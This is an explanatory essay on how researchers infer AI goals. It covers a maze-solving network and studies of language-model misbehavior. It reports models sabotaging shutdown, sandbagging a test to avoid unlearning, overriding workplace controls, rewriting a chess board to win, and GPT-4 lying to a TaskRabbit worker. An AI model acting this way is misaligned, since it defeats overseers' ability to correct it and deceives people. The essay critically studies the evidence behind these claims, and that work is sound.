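| Random mazes with a decision square and the cheese outside that region | 71.4% | Usually cheese |
| 15×15, cheese in the bottom-right corner | 40% | Cheese or top-right corner |
| 25×25, cheese in the bottom-right corner | Very rarely | Top-right corner |

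None of these sets is the correct one. Someone could make the network look like a cheese-seeker by testing it in small mazes with the cheese fairly near the top right, or like a corner-seeker by using large mazes with the cheese far away.

Turner and colleagues picked the mazes in their forum post by hand, to show the mouse competently pursuing both the cheese and the top-right corner. They disclosed this in a footnote and warned that the selection "paints a somewhat slanted view", because the mouse reaches the cheese in many test mazes. In one pair of mazes, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the top-right corner but won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from that corner.

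The count of two goals depends partly on what the researchers were looking for. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one, it settles on the right-hand side, well below the corner. Turner and colleagues wrote that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal and so "wrote off deviations" as exceptions, a mistake they noticed only late in the project. The later statistics don't show how often the mouse goes to neither place, because they record only whether it reached the cheese. Decision squares are also defined with the corner as the alternative to the cheese, so researchers who suspected that the mouse just goes right would have looked for different forks in the maze.

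### Eleven features, then three

Mini and colleagues next asked whether features of a maze predict where the mouse goes. If they do, the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner isn't purely random. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, in this case that the mouse reaches the cheese. A negative weight on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is greater.

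Ten of the 11 candidate features were distances between two landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square, measured either in a straight line or in steps along the maze. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the game's grid. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese is right 71.4% of the time. Six features did better on their own, with accuracies from 73.2% to 77.5%, and the other five did slightly worse. The six together reached 84.1%.

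The researchers kept three of the six:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

These three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. Compared with always guessing "cheese", they removed about 38% of the errors.

The researchers dropped the other three because many of the distances measure nearly the same thing. For example, the distance from the cheese to the top-right square is almost interchangeable with its distance to the top-right region. A regression can give one of them a large negative weight and the other a positive weight without changing its predictions much, so the sign of either weight may mean nothing. The variance inflation factor measures how much a feature's overlap with the others multiplies the variance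 of its weight, and values above 4 are a warning sign. For these two distances it was about 108, which makes the standard errors of their weights roughly ten times as large as they would be without the overlap.

The same problem had already appeared in the forum post, which reported four useful features. The fourth feature's sign surprised the team because it meant the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner region. A reader, Dan Braun, warned that correlated features can have misleading signs. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Grietzer and Turner (2023) then redid the analysis, keeping only features that predicted the outcome on their own and whose weights had the same sign alone and in combination. The fourth feature did not predict the outcome on its own, and they concluded that its effect was a statistical artifact.

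They may well be right, but their rule favored features that behaved as they expected. All six features that beat the baseline had negative weights on their own, as expected, so a feature's sign was stable only if it stayed negative. Another reader had found the positive sign natural, because a mouse that is less likely to walk to a distant corner is more likely to go for the cheese. A mouse would behave this way if it had two fixed destinations and found each less attractive the farther away it was.

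### A feature that failed on new mazes

To check the three remaining features, Grietzer and Turner repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, tried 200 random subsets of the features, and ran the network on a second batch of 10,000 new mazes. The first two checks reused the original mazes. The random splits test whether the result depends on a few unusual mazes.

Most of the results held up in the second batch, but dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. In the first batch, it had reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Grietzer and Turner called this their "biggest source of doubt" about the feature and described their evidence for it as weak. The later paper states that its conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes but doesn't mention this exception. Its main text concludes that visual closeness to the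 cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it, although the wording in an appendix is more cautious.

The two accounts also differ on how stable the signs were. The distance from the cheese to the top-right square changed sign in a few of the 200 subsets according to the forum post, but none of the three features ever did according to the paper.

The doubtful feature is worth only 0.7 points, but it matters for explaining the mouse's behavior. A mouse that values cheese less the longer it takes to reach would care about the number of steps, not the straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. An effect of straight-line distance would therefore be evidence against the simplest explanation, in which the mouse weighs fixed values for the cheese and the corner against the time needed to reach them. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, and the summary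 of the first forum post reported it. He later said he would have left it out.

Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the 1×1 and 2×2 networks, which didn't pursue cheese outside the corner region. The number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative weights in all 13. The straight-line distance to the cheese had a negative weight in nine networks, a weight of zero in three and a positive weight in one.

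The best evidence about the mouse's choices comes from mazes that the team edited by hand. Lengthening the route to the cheese without moving anything else reliably made the mouse less likely to take its first step along it. The first step matters because the network picks its moves partly at random, so a longer route also gives the mouse more chances to go astray. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make, and their results were mixed.

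### Predictions recorded before publication

The team took some precautions against hindsight. Its members wrote down predictions throughout the project. Shortly before the team published any results, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (Turner, 2023) asked readers for their predictions too. Turner promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. The post already stated both filters and listed the ten distances that the paper later used. For each distance, readers gave a probability that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when the distance was shorter, controlling for the other distances.

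Some readers predicted well. One gave a 90% probability that the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right square would matter, and only 35% that the distance between the decision square and the top-right square would. The first distance turned out to matter most. Another reader guessed that the mouse might go for cheese within about five squares and ignore it beyond that, but Grietzer and Turner found a fairly smooth decline with distance.

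Readers agreed much less about how to describe the network. They had to divide 100% among a single objective, several goals that depend on context, and "something else weirder". One gave 80% to a single objective, another gave 60% to several goals, and a third gave 99% to something weirder. When asked how likely several goals were, the third reader wrote "depends on your definition".

Because the team published the filters and distances before the results, it can't have invented them in response to criticism. But it had already finished its first phase of experiments, so it could have chosen them after seeing how the mouse behaved. Its ideas about which distances mattered came from watching videos of the same network. The post also gave no rule for deciding which features to keep, and the list of important features shrank from four to three after publication.

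Turner also promised a post comparing the team's predictions with the results, but it isn't among the four in his collection of the project's posts, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*. The team reported that it correctly predicted an effect of straight-line distance and wrongly predicted the sign of the fourth feature, but readers can't check these against a full list of hits and misses. A commenter on the prediction post had warned that people can explain away a wrong prediction while keeping the assumption behind it. He suggested also writing down what to expect if the assumption is false. The team had no such statement to consult when the fourth feature's sign contradicted its prediction.

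### Several goals, or a cheese-finder that often fails

The team interprets the results through shard theory, the idea that reinforcement learning builds many separate influences, called shards, on an agent's decisions. Each shard becomes active in situations like those that strengthened it. On this view, one shard pulls the mouse towards the cheese, most strongly when the cheese is near the mouse or the top-right corner, and another pulls it towards the corner.

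The regression alone cannot establish that the mouse has several context-dependent goals. It predicts where the mouse ends up from three distances and has no variable for goals. A mouse that only wanted cheese, but got worse at finding it the farther the cheese was from the familiar corner, could produce the same three negative weights. A goal with enough conditions attached can fit almost any behavior, so the hypothesis of several goals needs to predict something that the cheese-only hypothesis does not.

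A reader of Grietzer and Turner's post argued that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents, and predicted that slightly better training would produce a "pure cheese-finder". One author replied that the network had trained until it got the cheese in nearly every episode, and that a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer had done so too. Networks that a team member retrained from scratch behaved similarly. This evidence answers the objection that the network is too small or undertrained well, but success in training doesn't show that it can find cheese equally well elsewhere.

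The reader also predicted that the 15×15 network would reach the cheese more than 95% of the time, and the author, pointing to Langosco and colleagues' results, answered "Nice prediction!" The two nearly agreed about a possible experiment in which the cheese would appear in 25 squares scattered across the maze during training. The author thought this had a good chance of producing something closer to a mouse that seeks cheese everywhere. If so, the corner goal comes from where the cheese was in training. Both sides could accept that, but they would still disagree about whether to call the corner-seeking a goal.

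In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo objected to shard theory more generally. He called it "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", because he thought it mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. But in a discussion of the first forum post, the team listed claims that could turn out to be false, including that researchers can use past rewards to predict which goal a situation will activate, and that they can manipulate the parts of a goal separately.

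Some evidence does count against the idea that the mouse seeks only cheese. When Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, the mouse still tended to head for the top right. It had no need to search where the cheese used to be, because the network sees the whole maze.

The evidence from inside the network supports the cheese goal better than the corner goal. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the network that track the cheese's position. Each channel is a grid of numbers. When they replaced these numbers with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement numbers came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The network therefore represents the cheese's position and uses it, though a commenter asked why this should count as part of a motivation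 rather than a belief about where the cheese is.

They identified no such channels for the corner. Adding a certain pattern of numbers made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. But not finding such channels is weak evidence against a goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which builds on this work, found no channels devoted to particular targets even in an agent that collects several kinds of object.

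The follow-up with the cheese in the bottom-right corner examined a later stage of the network, where one channel is strongly active when the route to the cheese leads up. In mazes like those in training, this signal was almost always correct. In other 25×25 mazes where the channel was strongly active, the mouse still went up 95% of the time but usually didn't find the cheese. Modifying the channel raised the mouse's success with cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. A commenter interpreted the result as an example of shard theory, and the follow-up's author agreed that the theory fitted well. But the channel could equally be part of a single cheese-finding mechanism that gives wrong directions in mazes unlike those in training.

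## Rewriting language-model scenarios until a motive appears or disappears

A scenario for a language model is mostly text, so a researcher can reword it in minutes, and in many more ways than they could rearrange a maze. Studies of misbehavior usually give the model a task in an invented workplace and an opportunity to do something its users wouldn't want. When the model takes the opportunity, researchers often disagree about why. It may be avoiding shutdown or retraining, trying to finish its task, or misreading its instructions. Researchers try to settle the question by rewriting the scenario, some until the model misbehaves and others until it stops.

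### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied what leads models to unsanctioned behavior, which means actions a model takes on its own that people would disapprove of. The first versions of their scenarios typically produced none, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. They believe other researchers commonly do the same, and they note that the team behind the blackmail experiment listed its own adjustments. They consider this practice acceptable for showing that a model's safeguards can fail, but they think it undermines attempts to explain the failure.

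Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a company plans to discontinue the model, and the model behaves well. They keep changing the scenario until the model misbehaves. Then they delete the threat, change nothing else, and see less misbehavior. The misbehavior rate would probably have fallen even if the threat had never mattered, because the researchers had picked a version with an unusually high rate, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model was protecting itself. A result selected for being extreme tends to be less extreme when someone measures it again, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

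The general mistake is circular analysis, which means using the same data to select something and then to analyze it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) applied the term to brain research and also called the mistake "double dipping". The website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, demonstrates it with a simulated brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. If researchers choose which points to include by how much more they respond to A than to D, the region appears to respond more to A than to B (p < 0.01), because points that happened to measure too high in condition A were more likely to be included. The false difference disappears if the researchers choose the points with separate data.

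Begley reported in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte and colleagues had found the mistake in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers (42%) published in five leading journals in a single year.

### Thirty wordings of one scenario

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, regardless of how the scenario is worded or whether it contains a threat. A researcher writes 30 versions, all with the threat, and runs each 20 times. Each version has a 7.5% chance of showing misbehavior in at least three of its 20 runs (15%). The chance that at least one of the 30 versions does so is 1 − 0.925³⁰, or about 90%. On average, the highest-scoring version shows misbehavior in about 17% of runs. The researcher keeps that version, deletes the threat and runs it again. The rate now averages 5%, so the threat appears to have more than tripled the misbehavior.

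Running the chosen version again with the threat still in place would expose this mistake, because that rate would average 5% too.

Rerunning a scenario can show that its high rate of misbehavior wasn't chance, but not that a motive caused it. A model might misbehave 2% of the time in most wordings of a scenario but 30% of the time in a few, for reasons nobody could have predicted. A long enough search will find one of those few, and it will keep producing a rate of about 30% in new runs. But if the high rate depends on an exact combination of sentences, almost any edit could bring it back to 2%, whether the edit deletes the threat to the model or changes the name of the company. The researcher therefore also has to test other edits of about the same size that should be irrelevant to the model's motives. The drop after deleting the threat is evidence of self-preservation only if it is larger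 than the drop after those edits.

The same error can also make a threat seem to improve the model's behavior. If the researcher had tuned the scenario without a threat and then added one, the rate would again have tended to fall.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by judging each modification on randomly chosen versions of a scenario, not just the version most likely to produce misbehavior. They think this protects their comparisons between versions. But they still built the scenarios to bring out unsanctioned behavior, so the scenarios aren't typical. They say it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings.

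### Does a model that blocks its shutdown want to survive?

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes their results. Thirteen models solved a list of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

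Schlatter and colleagues then tried clearer instructions. When they told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that this applied even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when they wrote that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, without a clear ranking. They gave accepting shutdown priority and told the models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. According to Thorstad, this eliminated resistance in all three models they tested. The models also did not resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

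In December 2025, a participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, checked both findings with Palisade's code. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs when its instructions included a request to allow shutdown, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With instructions modeled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The instructions therefore also worked outside the setup for which Rajamanoharan and Nanda had written them.

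In a fundraising post that December, Palisade Research repeated its claim that some models had disabled shutdown scripts despite explicit instructions not to. It explained this by saying that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. That is different from a drive to survive, and fairly close to what the DeepMind researchers believed. Palisade also conceded that behavioral research mostly produces existence proofs, from which researchers learn less than Palisade would like about when and why models act as they do.

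The clearer instructions show that these models accept shutdown when they know it takes priority, but not why they resisted before. A model whose only goal was to finish its task would comply, and so would one that slightly preferred to keep running but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Telling the models that they would be wiped may not have separated these explanations. Only the second model would care, and under such strong instructions, a weak preference for survival might not have been enough to raise resistance above zero. Adding the same threat to a version in which models resist about half the time would be a more sensitive test.

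The threat gives a model that values survival more reason to resist, but Thorstad treats it as an explanation that makes the request clearer. If he is right, the threat could also reduce resistance.

Thorstad doubts that the original study supports broad worries about models resisting shutdown, partly because it used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake. He also thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That judgment depends on which instructions one counts, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted in at least 88% of runs when they weren't told to allow the shutdown.

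Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would see this as a sign of danger. The researchers nevertheless consider it formally equivalent to many experiments in which a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down. A control based on this idea would keep the conflict but replace the shutdown with something harmless. For example, the next request could trigger a transfer of the remaining problems to a colleague. If a model got around the transfer as often as it got around shutdown, its resistance would have little to do with being shut down.

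### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested several motives with one set of seven computer-based office tasks, some of which involved the coming shutdown of a machine or a training run. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as overriding a control, that was against the rules in most versions. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The researchers changed one feature at a time, in the same way for every task. The table gives the number of runs, out of 210, in which a model took the shortcut.

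| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Block the approved procedure | 4 | 37 |
| Permit the shortcut | 4 | 17 |
| Keep the shortcut permitted but make it useless | 17 | 1 |
| Describe the task as critical | 4 | 4 |
| Add existential language to the critical version | 4 | 3 |

Models took the shortcut mainly when it helped them finish the task, and dramatic language made no visible difference. This is more consistent with a tendency to complete tasks than with a fear of the consequences. The researchers reviewed the cases and confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved procedure first.

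The evidence is less general than 1,680 runs might suggest, because two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, and 73 came from just three of the seven tasks. The last two rows contain too few cases to rule out a modest effect of high stakes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their tests record models' behavior, not their goals.

### Deliberate underperformance

Another dispute concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, reexamined a scenario based on earlier work by Apollo Research, which tests AI models. A model taking an arithmetic test finds a document stating that if it scores above 50%, its developers will not deploy it and will train it to unlearn what it knows. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about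 60% of runs (the post gives both 59.3% and 60.5%). OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6% of runs.

Kroiz and colleagues found another possible explanation for the models' apparent self-protection when they read R1's written reasoning. R1 often quoted a sentence about finding out whether it could be deployed. Since only low scorers would be deployed, R1 concluded that its users wanted a low score.

Kroiz and colleagues tried two rewrites, both of which removed the sentence and made the document longer. One also marked the passage about consequences as meant for developers and not for models, and R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5%. The other moved the consequences into a list of past changes at the end of the document and noted that the policy still applied. With that version, R1's rate fell to 4.2%, close to its rate when it had a reason to do well, and o3's fell to 0%. The researchers concluded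 that confusion about what the user wanted fully explained the low scores.

R1's reasoning supports them, but the rewrites are weaker evidence because they changed several things at once. A model that feared unlearning would also be less likely to underperform if the warning were harder to notice or carried a label telling models to ignore it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Version of the scenario | Model misreads what its users want | Model wants to avoid unlearning |
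|---|---|---|
| Original | Low scores | Low scores |
| Misleading sentence removed, consequences still prominent | Normal scores | Low scores |
| Sentence and consequences both concern a different model | Low scores | Normal scores |
| Misleading sentence removed, consequences less prominent | Normal scores | Fewer low scores |

The published rewrites belong in the last row, where both explanations predict an improvement. Rewrites of the kinds in the two middle rows would distinguish between the explanations. The same problem arises with CoinRun levels that look different but in which "move right" and "reach the wall" still predict the same behavior, though it is much harder to see everything that has changed in a page of text.

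### Rewriting until the behavior stops

Researchers can be as selective in making a behavior disappear as in making it appear. Suppose ambiguity plays no part in a model's misbehavior, but each clarifying edit has an independent one-in-four chance of stopping it anyway. A researcher who tries up to ten edits then has a 94% chance of finding one that works, so finding one does little to show whether ambiguity caused the misbehavior.

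Kroiz and colleagues described two rewrites that worked on R1 and found similar results with a second model. But they had focused on R1, whose rate was uniquely high among open-source models. A model that reacts unusually strongly to one text will probably react less strongly to most others. A fair comparison would include a rewrite of the same length that left both the misleading sentence and the consequences unchanged.

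An experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues shows how little a successful rewrite can reveal about a model's motive. The researchers took the three tasks with the most shortcuts, blocked the approved procedure and ran the two Gemini models again. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then separately tested a reminder of the policy, a statement of the limits in the prompt, and an approved way to report the obstacle. Each change reduced the count to 4 of 18. Had they tried only the reminder, they might have concluded that the models had overlooked the policy, rather than that they had lacked an honest way out, which the reporting channel alone might have suggested.

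To show that a scenario is poor evidence for self-preservation, a critic needs only one plausible rival explanation that the scenario can't exclude. The critics of both experiments have offered one. But a critic who says that ambiguity "fully" explains the behavior is making a claim about its cause, and so needs to exclude self-preservation as carefully as the original researchers should have excluded confusion.

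Kroiz and colleagues advise other researchers to remove ambiguity, hints and unrealistic details, but one of the two methods they describe for arriving at a good scenario is to start from these principles and revise the scenario until models show the behavior. This suits their purpose of creating puzzles for practicing how to investigate motives. It would not suit an estimate of how often models misbehave, and any later comparison between versions would face the problem that Järviniemi and colleagues describe.

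### Comparison conditions and levels of evidence

Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of misbehavior have no proper comparison. In effect, these studies show that models sometimes behave imperfectly, which odd inputs and chance would produce without any bad intent. One study measured how often models cheated at chess against a strong program. It counted unexpected moves as cheating because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, but they might also just be bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

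They also point out that people retelling a result can leave out the researchers' part in the scenario. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tries to hire someone through the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out computer programs, and pretends to be blind so that the worker will agree. The story omits that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

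Gupta, Nutter and colleagues measured how large such a missing baseline can be in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026). Their example was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on other subjects. They trained a small model on unpopular but harmless opinions about art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. They also scored one set of answers in several ways, changing the grading model and the treatment of borderline scores. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

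Gupta and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model behaves this way under stated conditions | A measured rate under those conditions |
| The behavior has harmful effects | The effect appears consistently across realistic variations |
| A particular cause explains the behavior | Experiments that change the proposed cause and test other explanations |

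By this standard, Schlatter and colleagues' percentages are good evidence that certain models resisted shutdown under certain instructions, but they are not enough to identify a motive. Gupta and colleagues use the dispute as an example of a study failing to measure a simpler explanation. Gupta and colleagues' definition of a cause includes the wording of a prompt, so the claim that ambiguous instructions produced the resistance also belongs in the last row. Testing clearer instructions is the right kind of experiment, but it tests one explanation more thoroughly than the competing explanations.

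### Searching for rare behavior

Dangerous behavior may be too rare to study without adjusting the scenario. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 ordinary runs, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of catching it, yet a million users could encounter it many times a day. So researchers have good reason to build scenarios that make it more likely. Kroiz and colleagues say that current models generally aren't misaligned enough to show such behavior consistently unless the scenario is somewhat contrived.

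Waiting for conclusive evidence could also cause harm. Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that missing a catastrophic risk would be far worse than raising a false alarm, and that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They agree that a behavior seen only in a test can justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting. But they object to presenting uncertain evidence as settled and ask researchers to label exploratory work as exploratory. Results from a tuned scenario can therefore justify investigating a model further, even if they are weak evidence about its goal.

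An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but every one they checked by hand was a false alarm. They warned, however, that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it would not be caught.

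In that study, another language model did much of the tuning. It played the users and the computer system, and it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, for instance after a refusal, so one test could contain several branches. If the model being tested had a 5% chance of misbehaving in each of ten independent branches, it would misbehave in at least one about 40% of the time, even though its average rate was still 5%. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguished between results for the last branch, any branch and the average over all branches. They also found that telling the other model to look for misalignment sometimes led it to turn harmless tasks into worrying ones, which made refusals more common, so they removed that instruction from some of the tests.

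Some evidence comes from ordinary use, where no researcher has tuned the situation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. AI systems had, for example, ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

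These cases show that such behavior also occurs outside contrived experiments. They can't show how common it is, because people post the conversations they find striking and nobody counts the rest. They are also weak evidence about motives, because many of the transcripts are screenshots that may leave out earlier instructions, and the arguments over shutdown and underperformance both depended on the exact instructions.

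## Study designs that limit the freedom to choose

Researchers can't undo the selection in transcripts that other people decided to post, but they can limit it in their own experiments. Most methods for this come from psychology and medicine. Each one restricts, or at least records, one kind of choice and leaves others open, so a good study combines several.

### Deciding before the agent plays

A team that preregisters a study writes down its hypotheses, variants, scoring rules and analysis in a dated file before it collects the data. If it later drops a variant because the agent behaved unexpectedly, or changes how it counts the levels where the agent got stuck, readers can see the change. The file takes some time to write, and it has to be specific. The predictions for the maze network, for example, were not specific enough, because they included no rule for choosing among the candidate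 features.

Preregistration protects less well when experiments are quick to run, because a team could run a whole experiment overnight, register the version that worked and run it again. To guard against this, the team can train new agents after registering, or generate the test levels from a number that nobody knew when the study was registered, such as the next lottery draw. Neither precaution helps much if the team has already tuned its variants on similar agents.

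The team can also have a generator choose the variants. This program lists the features that may change, such as the coin's height or the number of monsters, and draws a value for each at random. Nobody can leave out an awkward variant, but someone still has to write the generator. When Amin and Singh gave every possible wall in a maze a 50% chance of being there, nearly all the mazes had about half the possible walls, so they added a second method that produced more varied mazes. Some of the random mazes in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) had no solution, so they provided no evidence about what the person or agent in them wanted.

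Researchers also need variants for exploring. They can watch the agent in these as often as they like, repair faulty levels and revise their explanation, as long as they then test it on held-out variants that played no part in forming it. This prevents circular analysis but requires building more variants. The two sets are also easy to mix. Gringras (2026) planned a follow-up experiment on fresh test questions for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, but the paper discloses that all 600 also appeared in the main experiment.

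A log of every variant tried records choices that the plan didn't anticipate. Testing software can keep the log automatically with almost no extra work, and readers can use it to judge how much selection contributed to a published result. Järviniemi and colleagues give a rough account of the changes they made to their workplace scenarios. In some cases they rewrote large parts or tried around a dozen changes before models misbehaved, while in others a couple of changes were enough. A log can't include variants that researchers imagined but never built because they could guess what the agent would do.

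### Letting someone else build the variants

A variant can favor its designer's hypothesis even if the designer fixed it in advance, as happened when students wrote test sentences for opposing hypotheses. Researchers can instead recruit designers who don't know which answer is favored and so can't lean towards it. Landy and colleagues did this by giving their fifteen teams neutral questions. A team studying an agent could give outsiders the level editor and ask them to find out what determines where the character goes. For a well-known case like CoinRun, though, it may be hard to find capable designers who haven't heard the usual answer.

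Another option is to ask someone who holds a rival hypothesis to choose the test levels. A person who believes that the agent is heading for the wall will look for levels where "move right" fails. If the agent still moves right in those levels, this is stronger evidence than another success in levels that supporters of the claim built, because the behavior was less likely to fit the claim by accident. The two sides have to agree beforehand on what each result would mean, which takes time and goodwill. They also need a test of competence, since anyone can make an agent fail by building levels it can't play. If neither side has thought of the true explanation, their levels may not test it.

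### Reporting every reasonable analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers analyze the same data in every way they consider reasonable. For example, they might count an agent's deaths as failures or leave them out, and score either the first object it touches or its final position. They would then report all four combinations. A specification curve arranges the results by size, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a few particular choices. Running the extra analyses usually takes little computing. However, researchers still decide which analyses are reasonable, and including many near-identical ones can make a fragile result look stable.

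Gringras used this method to study scaffolds, meaning software that has a language model work in several steps or check its own answers. Six models answered safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in all 18 main analyses. Another scaffold, which adds a critic, lowered the share by 0.8 points in the primary analysis, but 74.2% of a wider set of 384 exploratory analyses showed a significant improvement. A researcher who ran only one analysis of the critic scaffold could therefore have reported either a small drop or a significant improvement.

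Even agreement among all 18 analyses doesn't show that the larger drop reflects less safe behavior. Splitting a question into parts usually removed its multiple-choice options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking safety questions in open-ended instead of multiple-choice form changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, perhaps partly because the two forms need different scoring methods. The drop may therefore come from the way the test measures safety, and analyzing the same data in more ways can't correct that.

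Researchers can also avoid choosing which agent to show by training several with different random seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed a simplified maze to do this at a large scale. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model twice, so most may have to limit their claims to one model. Agents trained with different seeds still share training levels and a network design, so they may all rely on a cue that nobody has noticed.

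### Choosing variants that separate goals

Researchers can still pick variants deliberately if they base the choice on what the candidate goals predict, before they see what the agent does. Amin and Singh's maze-choosing program draws ten random mazes, calculates what an agent would do in each under many candidate rewards, and picks the maze that would rule out the most candidates in the worst case. It observes the agent only after making that choice. Someone who watches an agent in ten mazes and publishes one, however, chooses after seeing the results. The program needed 16 mazes to reach the accuracy that random mazes reached after 25.

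Kleine Buening and colleagues instead have their program pick the environment where its best guess about the reward is likely to do worst, judged by the other rewards that still seem plausible. In their example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava, so watching the expert repeatedly in one maze reveals only the nearest goal. The program found all three goals from two routes in each of three mazes it chose, but three random mazes were not enough.

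The advantage of choosing environments was less consistent in four simulated control tasks, which included steering through a maze and making a jointed body hop. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained new agents on the inferred rewards and tested them in unseen environments, scoring them on a scale where 100 is expert performance. In two tasks, rewards inferred from chosen environments led to higher scores than rewards inferred from random ones (71 against 53, and 69 against 53). In the other two, they led to slightly lower scores, but the differences were within the margin of error.

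The method can require a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of rounds in the version for control tasks. It also assumes that the observed agent pursues its reward well and that the true reward is among the candidates. With only a few candidate goals, as in CoinRun, researchers can write out the predictions in a table and choose the variants by hand.

### Twelve factors, varied independently

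*Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi and colleagues, is the fullest recent example of combining several of these methods. The team preregistered questions about what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, then ran 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, a model drafts emails for an employee and may fail to send one it was asked to send. In another, a model filters a chief executive's messages and may suppress one that recommends shutting the model down.

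The team varied 12 factors. Six should matter to a model that acts strategically. These included a threat to replace it, a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, human review of its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included general instructions, the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

For each run, the team set every factor at random, independently of the others, so the result doesn't depend on one hand-picked combination. A workplace with all 12 factors has about 7.4 million possible combinations. The team estimated the effect of a threat by comparing runs with and without one across many settings of the other factors. It collected 628,653 runs and used logistic regression to measure how much each factor multiplied the odds of an unsanctioned action. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33%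 to 50%.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 factors explained. Their share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Giving a model a goal and putting that goal in conflict with people's goals had some of the largest effects, as did instructions to avoid unwanted actions or to act independently. More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflicts, though models varied a lot.

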